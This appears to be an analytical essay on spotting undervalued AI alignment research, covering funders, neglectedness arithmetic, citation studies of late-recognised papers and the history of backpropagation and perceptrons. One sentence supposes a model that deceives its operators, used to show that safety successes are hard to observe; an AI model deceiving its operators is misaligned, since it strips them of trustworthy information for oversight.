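# Spotting Undervalued AI Alignment Research Early

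## What makes an alignment research direction undervalued?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious unintended harm. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that such systems should remain under human oversight and control. Some researchers study the internal computations of a trained model (interpretability), some attack models to find how they fail (red-teaming), some change the training process, and some look for mathematical guarantees. A research direction is a line of work, like any of these, that has a shared method or question and is larger than one paper but smaller than a field.

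Research directions compete for people and money, and nobody knows which of them will matter once AI systems are far more capable than today's. Researchers have misjudged ideas before, including neural networks, which spent years out of favour and now underlie nearly all current AI. But many other ideas fell out of favour for good reasons.

### Who decides what gets done

The companies that build the most capable models run their own safety teams, which are well funded and work close to the newest systems. Resolution, a new nonprofit alignment lab, describes an "enormous difference in capital" between nonprofits and the leading companies in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Company teams also answer to their employers, and presumably favor work that helps with the next model.

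Outside the companies, much of the money is philanthropic. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which draws most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the arrangement by arguing that governments move too slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Few people decide where the money goes. A typical grant there needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the main limit on growth is staff time.

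A funder this size also shapes what people propose. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, listed 21 research areas, with a star beside the favourites and a dagger beside those that would face a high bar. Researchers could still apply with an idea in a daggered area, but they had an obvious reason to propose something else.

New donors should bring some fresh opinions, but their budgets won't be independent of one another. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and the OpenAI Foundation has made "AI Resilience" one of its first three programmes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the older private funders are also heavily invested in AI, so a fall in AI share prices could shrink most funders'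 budgets at once.

Governments also fund alignment research, often jointly with charities and companies. UK AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pools money from several governments, charities, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in total. AISI said at the time that the next round would open in the summer, but later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

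That kind of reversal matters most to academics and independent researchers. Academics can pick their own questions, limited by what they can publish and how much computing power they can get. Independent researchers have even more freedom but usually live from one grant to the next. An odd idea is likely to start with someone in one of these groups, and an open call may be the only way to fund it.

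### Neglected, unfashionable and undervalued

People who say that a direction gets too little attention may be making any of three claims.

A direction is *neglected* when few people work on it and it gets little funding, whether or not it deserves more. Anyone with a list of grants and a headcount can check this.

A direction is *fashionable* when it attracts people and money partly because others are already there. A large budget alone doesn't show that a direction is fashionable, since people and funders may have come because the work is good. An unfashionable direction doesn't attract people and money this way, but one committed donor can still fund it for years.

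A research direction is *undervalued* when an extra dollar or researcher would do more good there than where it would otherwise go. This compares uses of the next dollar, not of the whole budget.

Neglect is weak evidence that a research direction is undervalued, because funders may have good reasons to avoid it or may simply have overlooked it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats neglect as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, and uses ageing as an example. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its physical causes, partly because many scientists think prevention is very hard. Those scientists may be wrong, but their opinion is still evidence, and a donor who considers only neglect ignores it.

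A crowded research direction is still undervalued if the stakes are high enough and more researchers would be useful.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have a standard test for such comparisons. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum. It has three factors:

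- Importance (or scale) = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability (or solvability) = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar, which is the quantity needed to decide whether something is undervalued. Splitting it up helps because most people find it easier to guess what doubling a budget would achieve than what one more dollar would.

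*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts co-written by machine-learning safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applied the test to alignment directions, giving each factor one to three dots. Automated moral philosophy (building AI systems that can do original work in ethics) got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness, because nobody was working on it, and one for tractability. Adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) also got three for importance, but only one for neglectedness and two for tractability. Power-averseness, honesty and moral decision-making each got three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. All five directions got the same importance score, so it doesn't help rank them. A three-dot scale is also far too coarse for budgets that can differ twentyfold.

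Ratings like these are also easy to distort. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how a problem's neglect can count three times. It raises the score for neglectedness, for importance because neglect has left the problem serious, and for tractability because nobody has yet tried the best approaches. Ratings also depend on how a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does beside "global health". Almost any alignment researcher can describe a project narrowly enough to be the only person working on it.

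A high importance score is not enough to make a research direction undervalued, because the most important work is not always the most cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work in the neighbouring field of AI security. They ranked the areas by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness, meaning benefit relative to effort and resources. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems came top for importance, while a shared hub of security tools and guidance came top for cost-effectiveness. The hub was not among the ten most important areas, and neither were three of the next five areas on the cost-effectiveness list.

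### When neglect is a reason to spend

Neglectedness belongs in the test only if returns diminish, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If every million dollars bought the same amount of progress, it wouldn't matter whether a direction already had $5 million or $95 million.

The usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people do the easiest useful things first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites research by four economists who found that progress in crop yields, medicine and semiconductors takes more and more research effort. It treats logarithmic returns as most plausible, meaning that each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. An extra dollar would then achieve about a tenth as much on a problem that already has ten times the resources.

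The same curve can also arise when a direction needs one breakthrough that could cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. If the cost seems equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between those figures, the chance of having reached the breakthrough grows with the logarithm of total spending, even if no part of the work is easier than any other.

Now take two directions. Direction A has a 40% chance of mattering and gets $95 million. Direction B has a 10% chance and gets $5 million. If either one matters, the payoff is the same size, V. With logarithmic returns, spending *x* on a direction whose chance is *p* has an expected value of *p* × V × ln(*x*), give or take a constant. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, *p* × V ÷ *x*. V is the same on both sides and drops out of the comparison (*x* is in millions of dollars):

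| | Chance of mattering | Money | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 40% | $95 million | 0.4 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.0042 |
| Direction B | 10% | $5 million | 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 |
| Direction B, if less promising | 1% | $5 million | 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002 |

At a 10% chance, a marginal dollar does about 4.75 times as much good in B as in A, so B is undervalued even though A is four times as likely to matter. The best split of the $100 million would give A $80 million and B $20 million, because a marginal dollar would then do equal good in each.

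If the chance is 1%, the answer reverses. A marginal dollar does about 2.1 times as much good in A as in B, and B is overfunded even though its budget is as tiny as before. Its best share would be about $2.4 million. A and B break even at a chance of roughly 2.1%.

So whether B is undervalued depends much more on whether its chance of mattering is closer to 10% or 1% than on its budget, which anyone can look up. It is far from clear that anyone can tell 10% from 1% for a line of research that few people have tried.

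B's advantage also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grew with the square root of spending, B's advantage at a 10% chance would shrink from 4.75 times to about 1.09 times. If returns did not diminish at all, the dollar would do four times as much good in A as in B.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the neglectedness test, treats the assumption of diminishing returns as an empirical claim to check field by field. Preparatory work can make later work more productive, for instance by showing where the easy gains are. The essay also describes "clustered value problems", which yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place, and lists getting "friendly AI" (an older name for alignment) right as one example. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour contributes equally and it hardly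 matters how many came before.

The objection is right about the fixed amount, but nobody knows what that amount is for any alignment direction. If the uncertainty covers several powers of ten, the breakthrough argument above again gives a logarithmic curve. The objection is stronger when people have a fair idea of the cost. If B clearly needs $50 million to produce anything, a donor with $1 million should either find partners or not fund it.

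80,000 Hours concedes a further exception, which is that returns can increase while an issue is still extremely small, with fewer than 100 people working on it. Many alignment directions are that small, including all of the most neglected ones. A second or third researcher in a nearly empty direction may contribute more than the first, because the researchers can check each other's work. That would strengthen the case for B if others join the newcomer, and weaken it if no one does.

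The formula's result also depends on which resources it counts. For a problem that needs solving only once, such as finding a vaccine, 80,000 Hours counts all the resources ever spent on the research, not just this year's. A direction that was popular a decade ago but has few researchers now can look neglected on current figures even though its easy results have already been found.

### Why the question is hard to settle

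A share's later price gives some indication of whether a trader was right to think it cheap, but research directions have no price. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, list uncertainty about risk reduction per marginal dollar among the obstacles to progress. They had 53 experts rate areas from a list of 105 on importance and on whether $10 million could make significant progress. Experts can also agree on a common agenda, as they did in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both methods collect what experts already believe, so they may miss directions that experts have overlooked.

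Results also come late. Of the three factors, 80,000 Hours finds solvability the hardest to score, because it requires a forecast, while the others mostly require measurement. Even retrospective judgments are slow and partial. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger judges that his organisation's early bets on AI "have aged really well". He may well be right, but he was speaking more than a decade after he joined, and about his own organisation's bets. His verdict also covers AI work in general, so it does not show which directions within it deserved the money.

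Success at preventing harm is hard to see. If a model never deceives its operators, the safety technique may have worked, or the model might not have deceived anyone anyway. Researchers therefore rely on proxies. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how the field treats harm to Black communities, found that 93.8% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 relied on automated metrics and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. This puts research directions at a disadvantage when their benefits do not show up on benchmarks.

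B therefore looks much the same to a funder whether its chance is 10% or 1%. Either way, it has a small budget and a few researchers who say everyone else has missed something. If the funder waits for proof until others are convinced and B's budget reaches $20 million, the next dollar will do no more good there than in A. Can anyone tell undervalued directions from rightly ignored ones in time to act?

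## How often is good scientific work recognised late?

A funder weighing a neglected research direction would like to know how often neglected work turns out to matter. This is a *base rate*, meaning how common something is in a whole group, before any evidence about one case. Nobody has measured it for research directions, but information scientists have measured something close to it for papers. They search citation records for *delayed recognition*, in which researchers ignore a paper for years and then begin to cite it heavily.

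Famous cases can't show how often good scientific work is recognised late. AI researchers tend to think of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Other scientists think of Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 paper on plant hybrids took 34 years to be recognised by biologists, though some historians doubt that his contemporaries overlooked it. People remember these cases because the work was eventually recognised, and they don't tell stories about papers that deserved to be ignored.

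### From Mendel to the sleeping beauty

Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, and spent two decades looking for delayed recognition in it. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), he questioned the legend that Mendel's work was neglected in a note from 1970, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay, and followed with numerical tests in 1989 and 1990. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2* (Garfield, 1990) counted a paper as a case if it received ten or fewer citations in the year it turned ten and at least ten times as many in the year it turned 20. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index met both conditions.

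Two of those papers were recognised late for different reasons. Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts conflicted with ideas that went back to 1890. One journal rejected it, and by Ahlquist's account another published it only because Ahlquist was friends with a leading physiologist. The paper averaged eight citations a year until 1958 and received 134 in 1967. Thomas Anderson's 1951 method for preparing electron-microscope specimens didn't meet that resistance. Microscopists knew it from the pictures Anderson showed at meetings, but few adopted it until scanning electron microscopes became practical. Ahlquist's critics had misjudged good work, but Anderson's colleagues may have been right that the method was not yet much use to them, and a bigger grant for it in 1951 would probably have achieved little.

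Garfield started from famous papers. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation data at Leiden University, started from all papers and had a practical reason to. Scientists under evaluation kept telling van Raan's group that some paper of theirs was ahead of its time, a complaint van Raan named the "Mendel syndrome". To check such claims, van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, introduced the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper with strongly delayed recognition, and described each one by three quantities:

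- Length of sleep: how many years the paper drew few citations (five to ten in this study).
- Depth of sleep: citations per year over that period. An average of at most one is a deep sleep, and one to two is less deep.
- Intensity of awakening: citations per year over the following four years.

Of roughly a million papers from 1988, 48 were rarely cited for ten years and then drew more than 20 citations in the next four. Of those 48, 41 drew 30 or fewer. The most extreme case in the study was a 1986 physics paper by L. J. Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. The physicist Joseph Polchinski had meanwhile rediscovered the effect it described, and a colleague of his remembered the paper, probably because Romans had written it at their institute.

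Van Raan also fitted an equation to the counts, in which the number of sleeping beauties falls with the length of sleep to the power 2.7 and with the intensity of awakening to the power 6.6. Doubling the length of sleep therefore cuts the number by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the intensity cuts it by a factor of almost 100.

The term "sleeping beauty" caught on much faster than Garfield's "delayed recognition" had. By the end of 2004 other researchers had cited Garfield's 1980 essay only ten times, while van Raan's paper collected 14 citations in its second year alone. Mir and Ausloos conclude that Garfield's essay was itself a sleeping beauty, which awoke in 2007. The case is borderline, because the essay fails Garfield's own test and its 20 citations from 2007 to 2010 are one short of the minimum that van Raan counted as an awakening in 2004.

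### A score with no cut-offs

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) proposed the *beauty coefficient*, B, to avoid relying on such thresholds. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in its most-cited year. A paper scores high if its citations stay far below the line for a long time and then rise sharply to meet it.

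Write *c(t)* for the citations a paper receives at age *t*, in years, and *m* for the age at which its yearly citations peak. The height of the line at age *t* is

ℓ(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t ÷ m

and B adds up the shortfall below the line, year by year, until the peak:

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] ÷ max(1, c(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, m

Each year's shortfall is divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, so a shortfall counts for less in a year when people were already citing the paper. If citations peak in the year of publication, B is 0 by definition.

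The *awakening* is the age at which the point for that year's citations lies farthest from the line:

d(t) = |[c(m) − c(0)] × t − m × c(t) + m × c(0)| ÷ √([c(m) − c(0)]² + m²)

This is the distance from a point to a line. The denominator is the same every year, so the awakening is the year with the largest gap between ℓ(t) and c(t).

Take two papers that both peak at age 4 with ten citations:

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
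|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | |
| Late paper, citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Late paper, contribution to B | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Early paper, citations | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | |
| Early paper, contribution to B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.17 | 0 | about −1 |

The late paper's awakening is at age 3, the last year before its citations jump. The early paper's citations run above the line, so its B is slightly negative. The formula also gives the early paper an awakening, at age 2, but this is meaningless because the paper had no period of delayed recognition.

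When a paper has no citations before its peak, B reduces to c(m) × (m − 1) ÷ 2, so a paper that goes uncited for long enough can score highly even if its peak is low. For example, a paper with no citations until its hundredth year, when it received ten, would score 495. That would put it in the top 1,000 of the 22 million papers that Ke and colleagues scored, where the cut-off was about 318. B also leaves out everything after the peak, so a paper that is heavily cited for only one year can score as high as one that stays heavily cited. Ke and colleagues warn that comparing B across disciplines or periods can mislead, because citation habits differ.

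### What 22 million papers look like

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society and for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a database covering most fields, using a version that spanned 1900 to 2011. Most papers had low scores and a few had enormous ones, but the distribution had no gap that would naturally separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. They concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional".

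Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citations arrive at random, some papers will seem to awaken by luck alone. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this on the physics papers by reshuffling the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas a real 1951 paper on magnetism scored 1,722. A second simulation, in which papers with more citations attract still more, also fell far short of the real range. Both models are simple, but their results make luck a poor explanation for the extreme cases.

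Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600, and researchers began citing it heavily in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ranked second. Chemists began citing it heavily in 2007, when graphene had become a busy field. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data ranked sixth, and its citations took off in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete ranked 14th, and its citations took off in 1994. Einstein was already world-famous in 1935, so obscurity can't explain that delay.

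Late recognition usually came from outside the paper's own field. About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties drew at least 75% of their citations from other disciplines, judging by the journals involved. For instance, a 1977 anthropology paper by Wayne Zachary described the social network of a small group that split in two. It drew little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for algorithms that find communities. Anthropologists may have judged the paper's value to anthropology correctly. A funder who asks only specialists in a paper's own field could easily miss its value to other fields.

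### The case that it hardly ever happens

Garfield, meanwhile, had become sceptical of delayed recognition. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) followed 450,000 papers from 1980 and found that 60 of them, or 1.3 in every 10,000, drew few citations at first and many later. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

*Better late than never?*, the full study behind that article, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, suggests that late recognition is even rarer. The 60 papers had received at most one citation in their first three years. When the researchers instead required at most two citations in the first five years, only 16 papers qualified. Of the papers that still had no citations after five years, 0.3% had passed 15 citations by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers from 1980.

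The study was mainly meant to rebut the complaint that early citation counts are unfair to scientists. It found that scientists whose papers were recognised late had often written others that were cited at the normal speed. This is somewhat reassuring for a scientist under review, but it doesn't help a funder who has to judge one neglected idea.

The most useful base rate for late recognition comes from medicine. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) studied medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Of these, 5,247 went on to average at least five citations a year over the next five years and 4,281,407 did not, a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

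Including papers that sleep for more than five and up to 20 years before awakening roughly doubles the number of sleeping beauties, to around 10,000, but the rate is still only 2 or 3 in 1,000. Long sleepers add so few because awakening becomes much rarer with time. Among papers from 1998 to 2002, van Raan and Winnink found 1,568 that awoke after five years and 194 that awoke after ten. They estimate that doubling the length of sleep generally reduces the number that awaken by about a factor of ten, a somewhat steeper drop than van Raan estimated for all fields in 2004.

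### Why both sides can be right

The studies disagree much less once their definitions stand side by side. The rows below come, in order, from Garfield's 1990 essay, van Raan and Winnink, Glänzel and Garfield, and van Raan's 2004 paper:

| Starting group | Ignored at first | Recognised later | Late cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 750 most-cited papers | Up to 10 citations in the year at age 10 | Ten times as many at age 20 | About 270 |
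| Barely cited medical papers | Up to 1 citation a year for 5 years | At least 5 a year for the next 5 years | About 12 |
| All papers in the index from 1980 | At most 1 citation in 3 years | At least 50 citations and 10 times the journal's average | 1.3 |
| All papers from 1988 | Up to 1 citation a year for 10 years | More than 20 in the next 4 years | About 0.5 |

The biggest difference between the figures is the starting group. Garfield's figure is the share of the most famous papers that had a slow start, almost 3%, while the medical figure is the share of slow starters that did well, about 0.1%. Delayed recognition can be fairly common among great papers and still be very rare among ignored ones, because there are so many ignored papers.

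Pairs of papers can also be recognised late. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, looked for pairs that later authors began citing together only after at least ten years, as a sign that somebody had combined two old ideas. They found 1,196 such pairs among 940 million. But only 51,613 of the 940 million were ever frequently cited together, and the late pairs make up 2.3% of those.

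The measured rate of late recognition also depends on the thresholds used to define it. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) searched physics papers for late recognition using dozens of different settings. Of the papers with no citations for five years, about 1 in 19,000 then averaged at least five a year for two years. Allowing up to one citation a year during those first five years was alone enough to raise the rate to about 1 in 600.

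B avoids this problem until someone uses it to calculate the percentage of papers that are sleeping beauties, which requires a cut-off. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, interprets the study by Ke and colleagues as raising the share at least 100-fold over van Raan's 0.01%, to at least 1%. But Ke and colleagues set no cut-off, and counting the top 1% of scores as sleeping beauties makes the share 1% by definition. Zhao and colleagues note that users of B must choose the threshold themselves.

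A funder looking at ignored work needs the rate of late recognition among ignored work, so the medical figure of 1 in 1,000 is the better guide. To get from there to the 10% chance that made Direction B look undervalued in the earlier example, the funder would need evidence about 100 times as common among papers that later awaken as among those that don't. Even reaching the break-even chance of 2.1% would take evidence about 20 times as common.

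Research directions probably have better odds than papers. Most barely cited papers are routine work that nobody, perhaps including the authors, thought would change a field, while a direction proposed for a grant has at least a few capable people who believe in it. A direction also produces many papers, and one success among them may be enough. But five citations a year is a low bar. In van Raan's physics data, 1,801 of about 1.5 million papers met it for ten years after five years with few or no citations, but only four averaged 50 a year. If a direction has to transform its field to repay the money, the starting odds could be worse than 1 in 1,000.

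### What citation curves miss

All these figures measure recognition, so a valuable paper that nobody ever rediscovers counts as a failure. Ke and colleagues left out about 12.8 million papers with no citations, more than a third of their database, and some of those may be excellent. The share of ignored papers that deserved attention must therefore be higher than the share that was later recognised, but citation data can't show by how much.

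Garfield learned of one such paper because a reader wrote to him about it. In the 1920s the Norwegian researcher George Waaler tested 18,000 people for colour blindness and published a theory of how it is inherited. He could not get paid research work and took a job in forensic medicine. After retiring he returned to the data and published an updated theory in 1973 and 1974, and other researchers confirmed the results in 1986. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 1*, Garfield (1989) found only seven citations to the original paper since Waaler had drawn attention to it again, and suggested calling it an "uncited classic". By any of the tests above, it is one of the millions of papers that were never recognised.

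Citation counts can also make work look neglected when it wasn't, because ideas can spread without citations. Pearson's 1901 paper introduced what became principal component analysis, a way to summarise many variables with a few. Works in Progress points out that by 2002, when the paper supposedly awakened, every basic statistics course taught the technique. People used it constantly without citing Pearson. The same goes for Ronald Fisher's exact test, published in 1922, and for the 1949 paper on the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling to solve problems too complex to attack directly. Both papers seem to awaken after 2000, decades after the methods had become standard. A list of top sleeping beauties therefore mixes neglected ideas with ideas so familiar that people used them without citing the original paper.

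Gaps in a database can also make a paper look neglected. One of the 60 papers in the "myth" study, on statistical models for psychologists, looked neglected only because the researchers had searched the science index. In the social science index, it had been cited since 1981 and had more than 2,000 citations by 2000.

A late rise in citations doesn't show that a paper was right, either. The Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper started an argument between Einstein and Niels Bohr that lasted for the rest of their lives, and it made a headline in *The New York Times*. Physicists had hardly overlooked it, but they had no way to test it. John Bell supplied the theory in 1964, and better lasers allowed convincing experiments in the early 1980s. The results went against the "hidden variables" that Einstein had hoped would complete quantum mechanics. The paper had raised an excellent question, but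 its citations took off when Einstein's preferred answer was already in trouble.

Citations also don't track usefulness very closely. Osamu Shimomura first reported a green fluorescent protein from jellyfish in 1962, and researchers caught 85,000 jellyfish over 19 summers to get enough of it to study. Shimomura later admitted that he knew of no use for it at the time, and a reviewer could still have accurately called it useless in 1980. In 1994 Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that it could light up the workings of living cells, and it is now a routine tool in biology.

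## Why did neural networks and backpropagation wait so long?

Backpropagation and neural networks were both adopted late. Engineers and mathematicians had worked out backpropagation by 1970, but neural network researchers adopted it only in 1986. Neural networks made headlines in 1958, then fell out of favour twice before becoming the leading approach to AI after 2012. The two delays had different causes, and more money would probably have shortened one much more than the other.

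### How backpropagation works

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and passes on some function of the total. Training means changing the weights until the network gives the right outputs. This is easy for the last layer, because the trainer knows what those units should have produced, but much harder for the "hidden" units before it, because nobody knows what their outputs should be.

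Backpropagation solves this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards. The smallest useful example has one input *x*, one hidden unit with output *h*, and one final output *y*:

h = s(w₁x)

y = w₂h

E = ½ (y − t)²

Here *t* is the correct answer, *E* measures the error, and *s* is a smooth S-shaped function, s(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error by multiplying the effects along the path from that weight to the output:

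∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × s′(w₁x) × x

Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 4 and t = 1. Then h = 0.5 and y = 2, so the output is too high by 1. The slope of *s* at zero is 0.25, which makes the two results 0.5 for w₂ and 1 for w₁. Both weights are too high, and a small change in w₁ affects the error twice as much as the same change in w₂, so training lowers both a little and w₁ by twice as much. Training then repeats this with the next example.

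Both formulas start with the same factor, (y − t), and reusing shared factors saves a lot of computation in a large network. One backward sweep gives the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. The obvious alternative, nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in error, takes a separate run for every weight. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights.

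The method works only if *s* has a nonzero slope. Early researchers used units that output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. That function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so s′ is zero and the formula for w₁ gives zero no matter how large the error is.

### Many inventors

Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, traced the method through several fields, most of which had nothing to do with neural networks:

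| Year | Who | What for |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson, Stuart Dreyfus | Finding the best way to control a system, such as an aircraft in flight |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Tracking how rounding errors build up in long calculations |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Forecasting political trends, with some discussion of neural networks |
| 1981 | Paul Werbos | Neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker and, separately, Yann LeCun | Neural networks |
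| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Neural networks |

Control engineers developed early versions of backpropagation in the 1960s because a flight split into time steps has the same structure as a network split into layers. Each step depends on the one before, and the engineer wants to know how an early decision affects the final result. These versions did not take advantage of sparse connections in a network, so Linnainmaa's master's thesis has the best claim to being the source of the modern algorithm. The thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks.

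Werbos had neural networks in mind from the start. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he took the idea to Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky told him it was not promising, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on how to train a network with hidden units. By his account, a Harvard scientist agreed that it would work but said it was too slight for a PhD. Werbos later recalled that Yu-Chi Ho, who had published a mathematically similar method with Bryson in 1969, was among the sceptics.

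The political scientist Karl Deutsch saved Werbos's doctorate by suggesting that he apply the method to a model of nationalism. The thesis was titled *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*. In 1975 Werbos gave a copy to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, but it got buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether a title that mentioned neural networks would have helped. In 1981 Werbos proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith at MIT, who turned it down and, Werbos says, later helped fund Rumelhart's group.

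Most of this account comes from Werbos, who had a claim to priority to defend, but Minsky independently confirmed the main point. While answering a different question, he told Olazaran that he knew Werbos had thought of the idea. Minsky called it "trivial" and had not considered it practical.

Rumelhart, who told Olazaran that he had never heard of Werbos at the time, reinvented backpropagation in 1982. It took another three years to catch on within his own circle. Hinton first argued that it wouldn't work, and then that it would get stuck in poor solutions. He preferred his own Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random according to rules borrowed from physics. Rumelhart prepared slides on backpropagation for a 1983 meeting but gave a talk on a different method. Hinton returned to backpropagation only after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines.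 He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, but they all refused because real neurons don't send each other smoothly varying numbers, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

These people wanted neural networks to succeed, had computers and knew about backpropagation, but still underrated it, so a sympathetic funder would have had trouble judging it better.

### The perceptron and its critics

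Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist funded by the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), announced the perceptron in July 1958. The best-known version had 400 light sensors with fixed, random connections to a middle layer. Only the weights from the middle layer to the output were adjustable, so researchers call it a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights could do a task, his training rule would find one in a finite number of steps.

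*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran explains that it responded to how much the images overlapped and could not have distinguished squares from triangles.

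Many tasks were impossible for it whatever the weights. The standard example is "exclusive or", where a unit with two inputs should respond only when exactly one is on. Suppose the unit responds when its weighted total exceeds a threshold θ. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so θ is at least 0. It must respond to either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

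One hidden unit fixes this by responding only when both inputs are on and sending a strong negative signal to the output. But no one had a reliable way to set the hidden unit's weights during training. J. K. Hawkins described both the problem and the lack of a training rule in a 1961 review, and noted that the share of tasks a single layer can do becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added. With two on-off inputs it can do 14 of the 16 possible tasks, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536.

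Two other American groups ran into the same obstacle. Bernard Widrow's team at Stanford had a good rule for training one layer and, in Widrow's words, "tried, and tried, and tried" to extend it. By about 1966 the team had moved on to adaptive antennas, which worked. At about the same time, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute switched from neural networks to symbolic AI, in which people program a computer to manipulate explicit facts and rules.

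In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer machines could not practically tell whether a figure was in one piece or whether an image contained an odd number of dots. But they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile. Papert later admitted that part of their motive was to stop money and effort going into what they considered misleading work.

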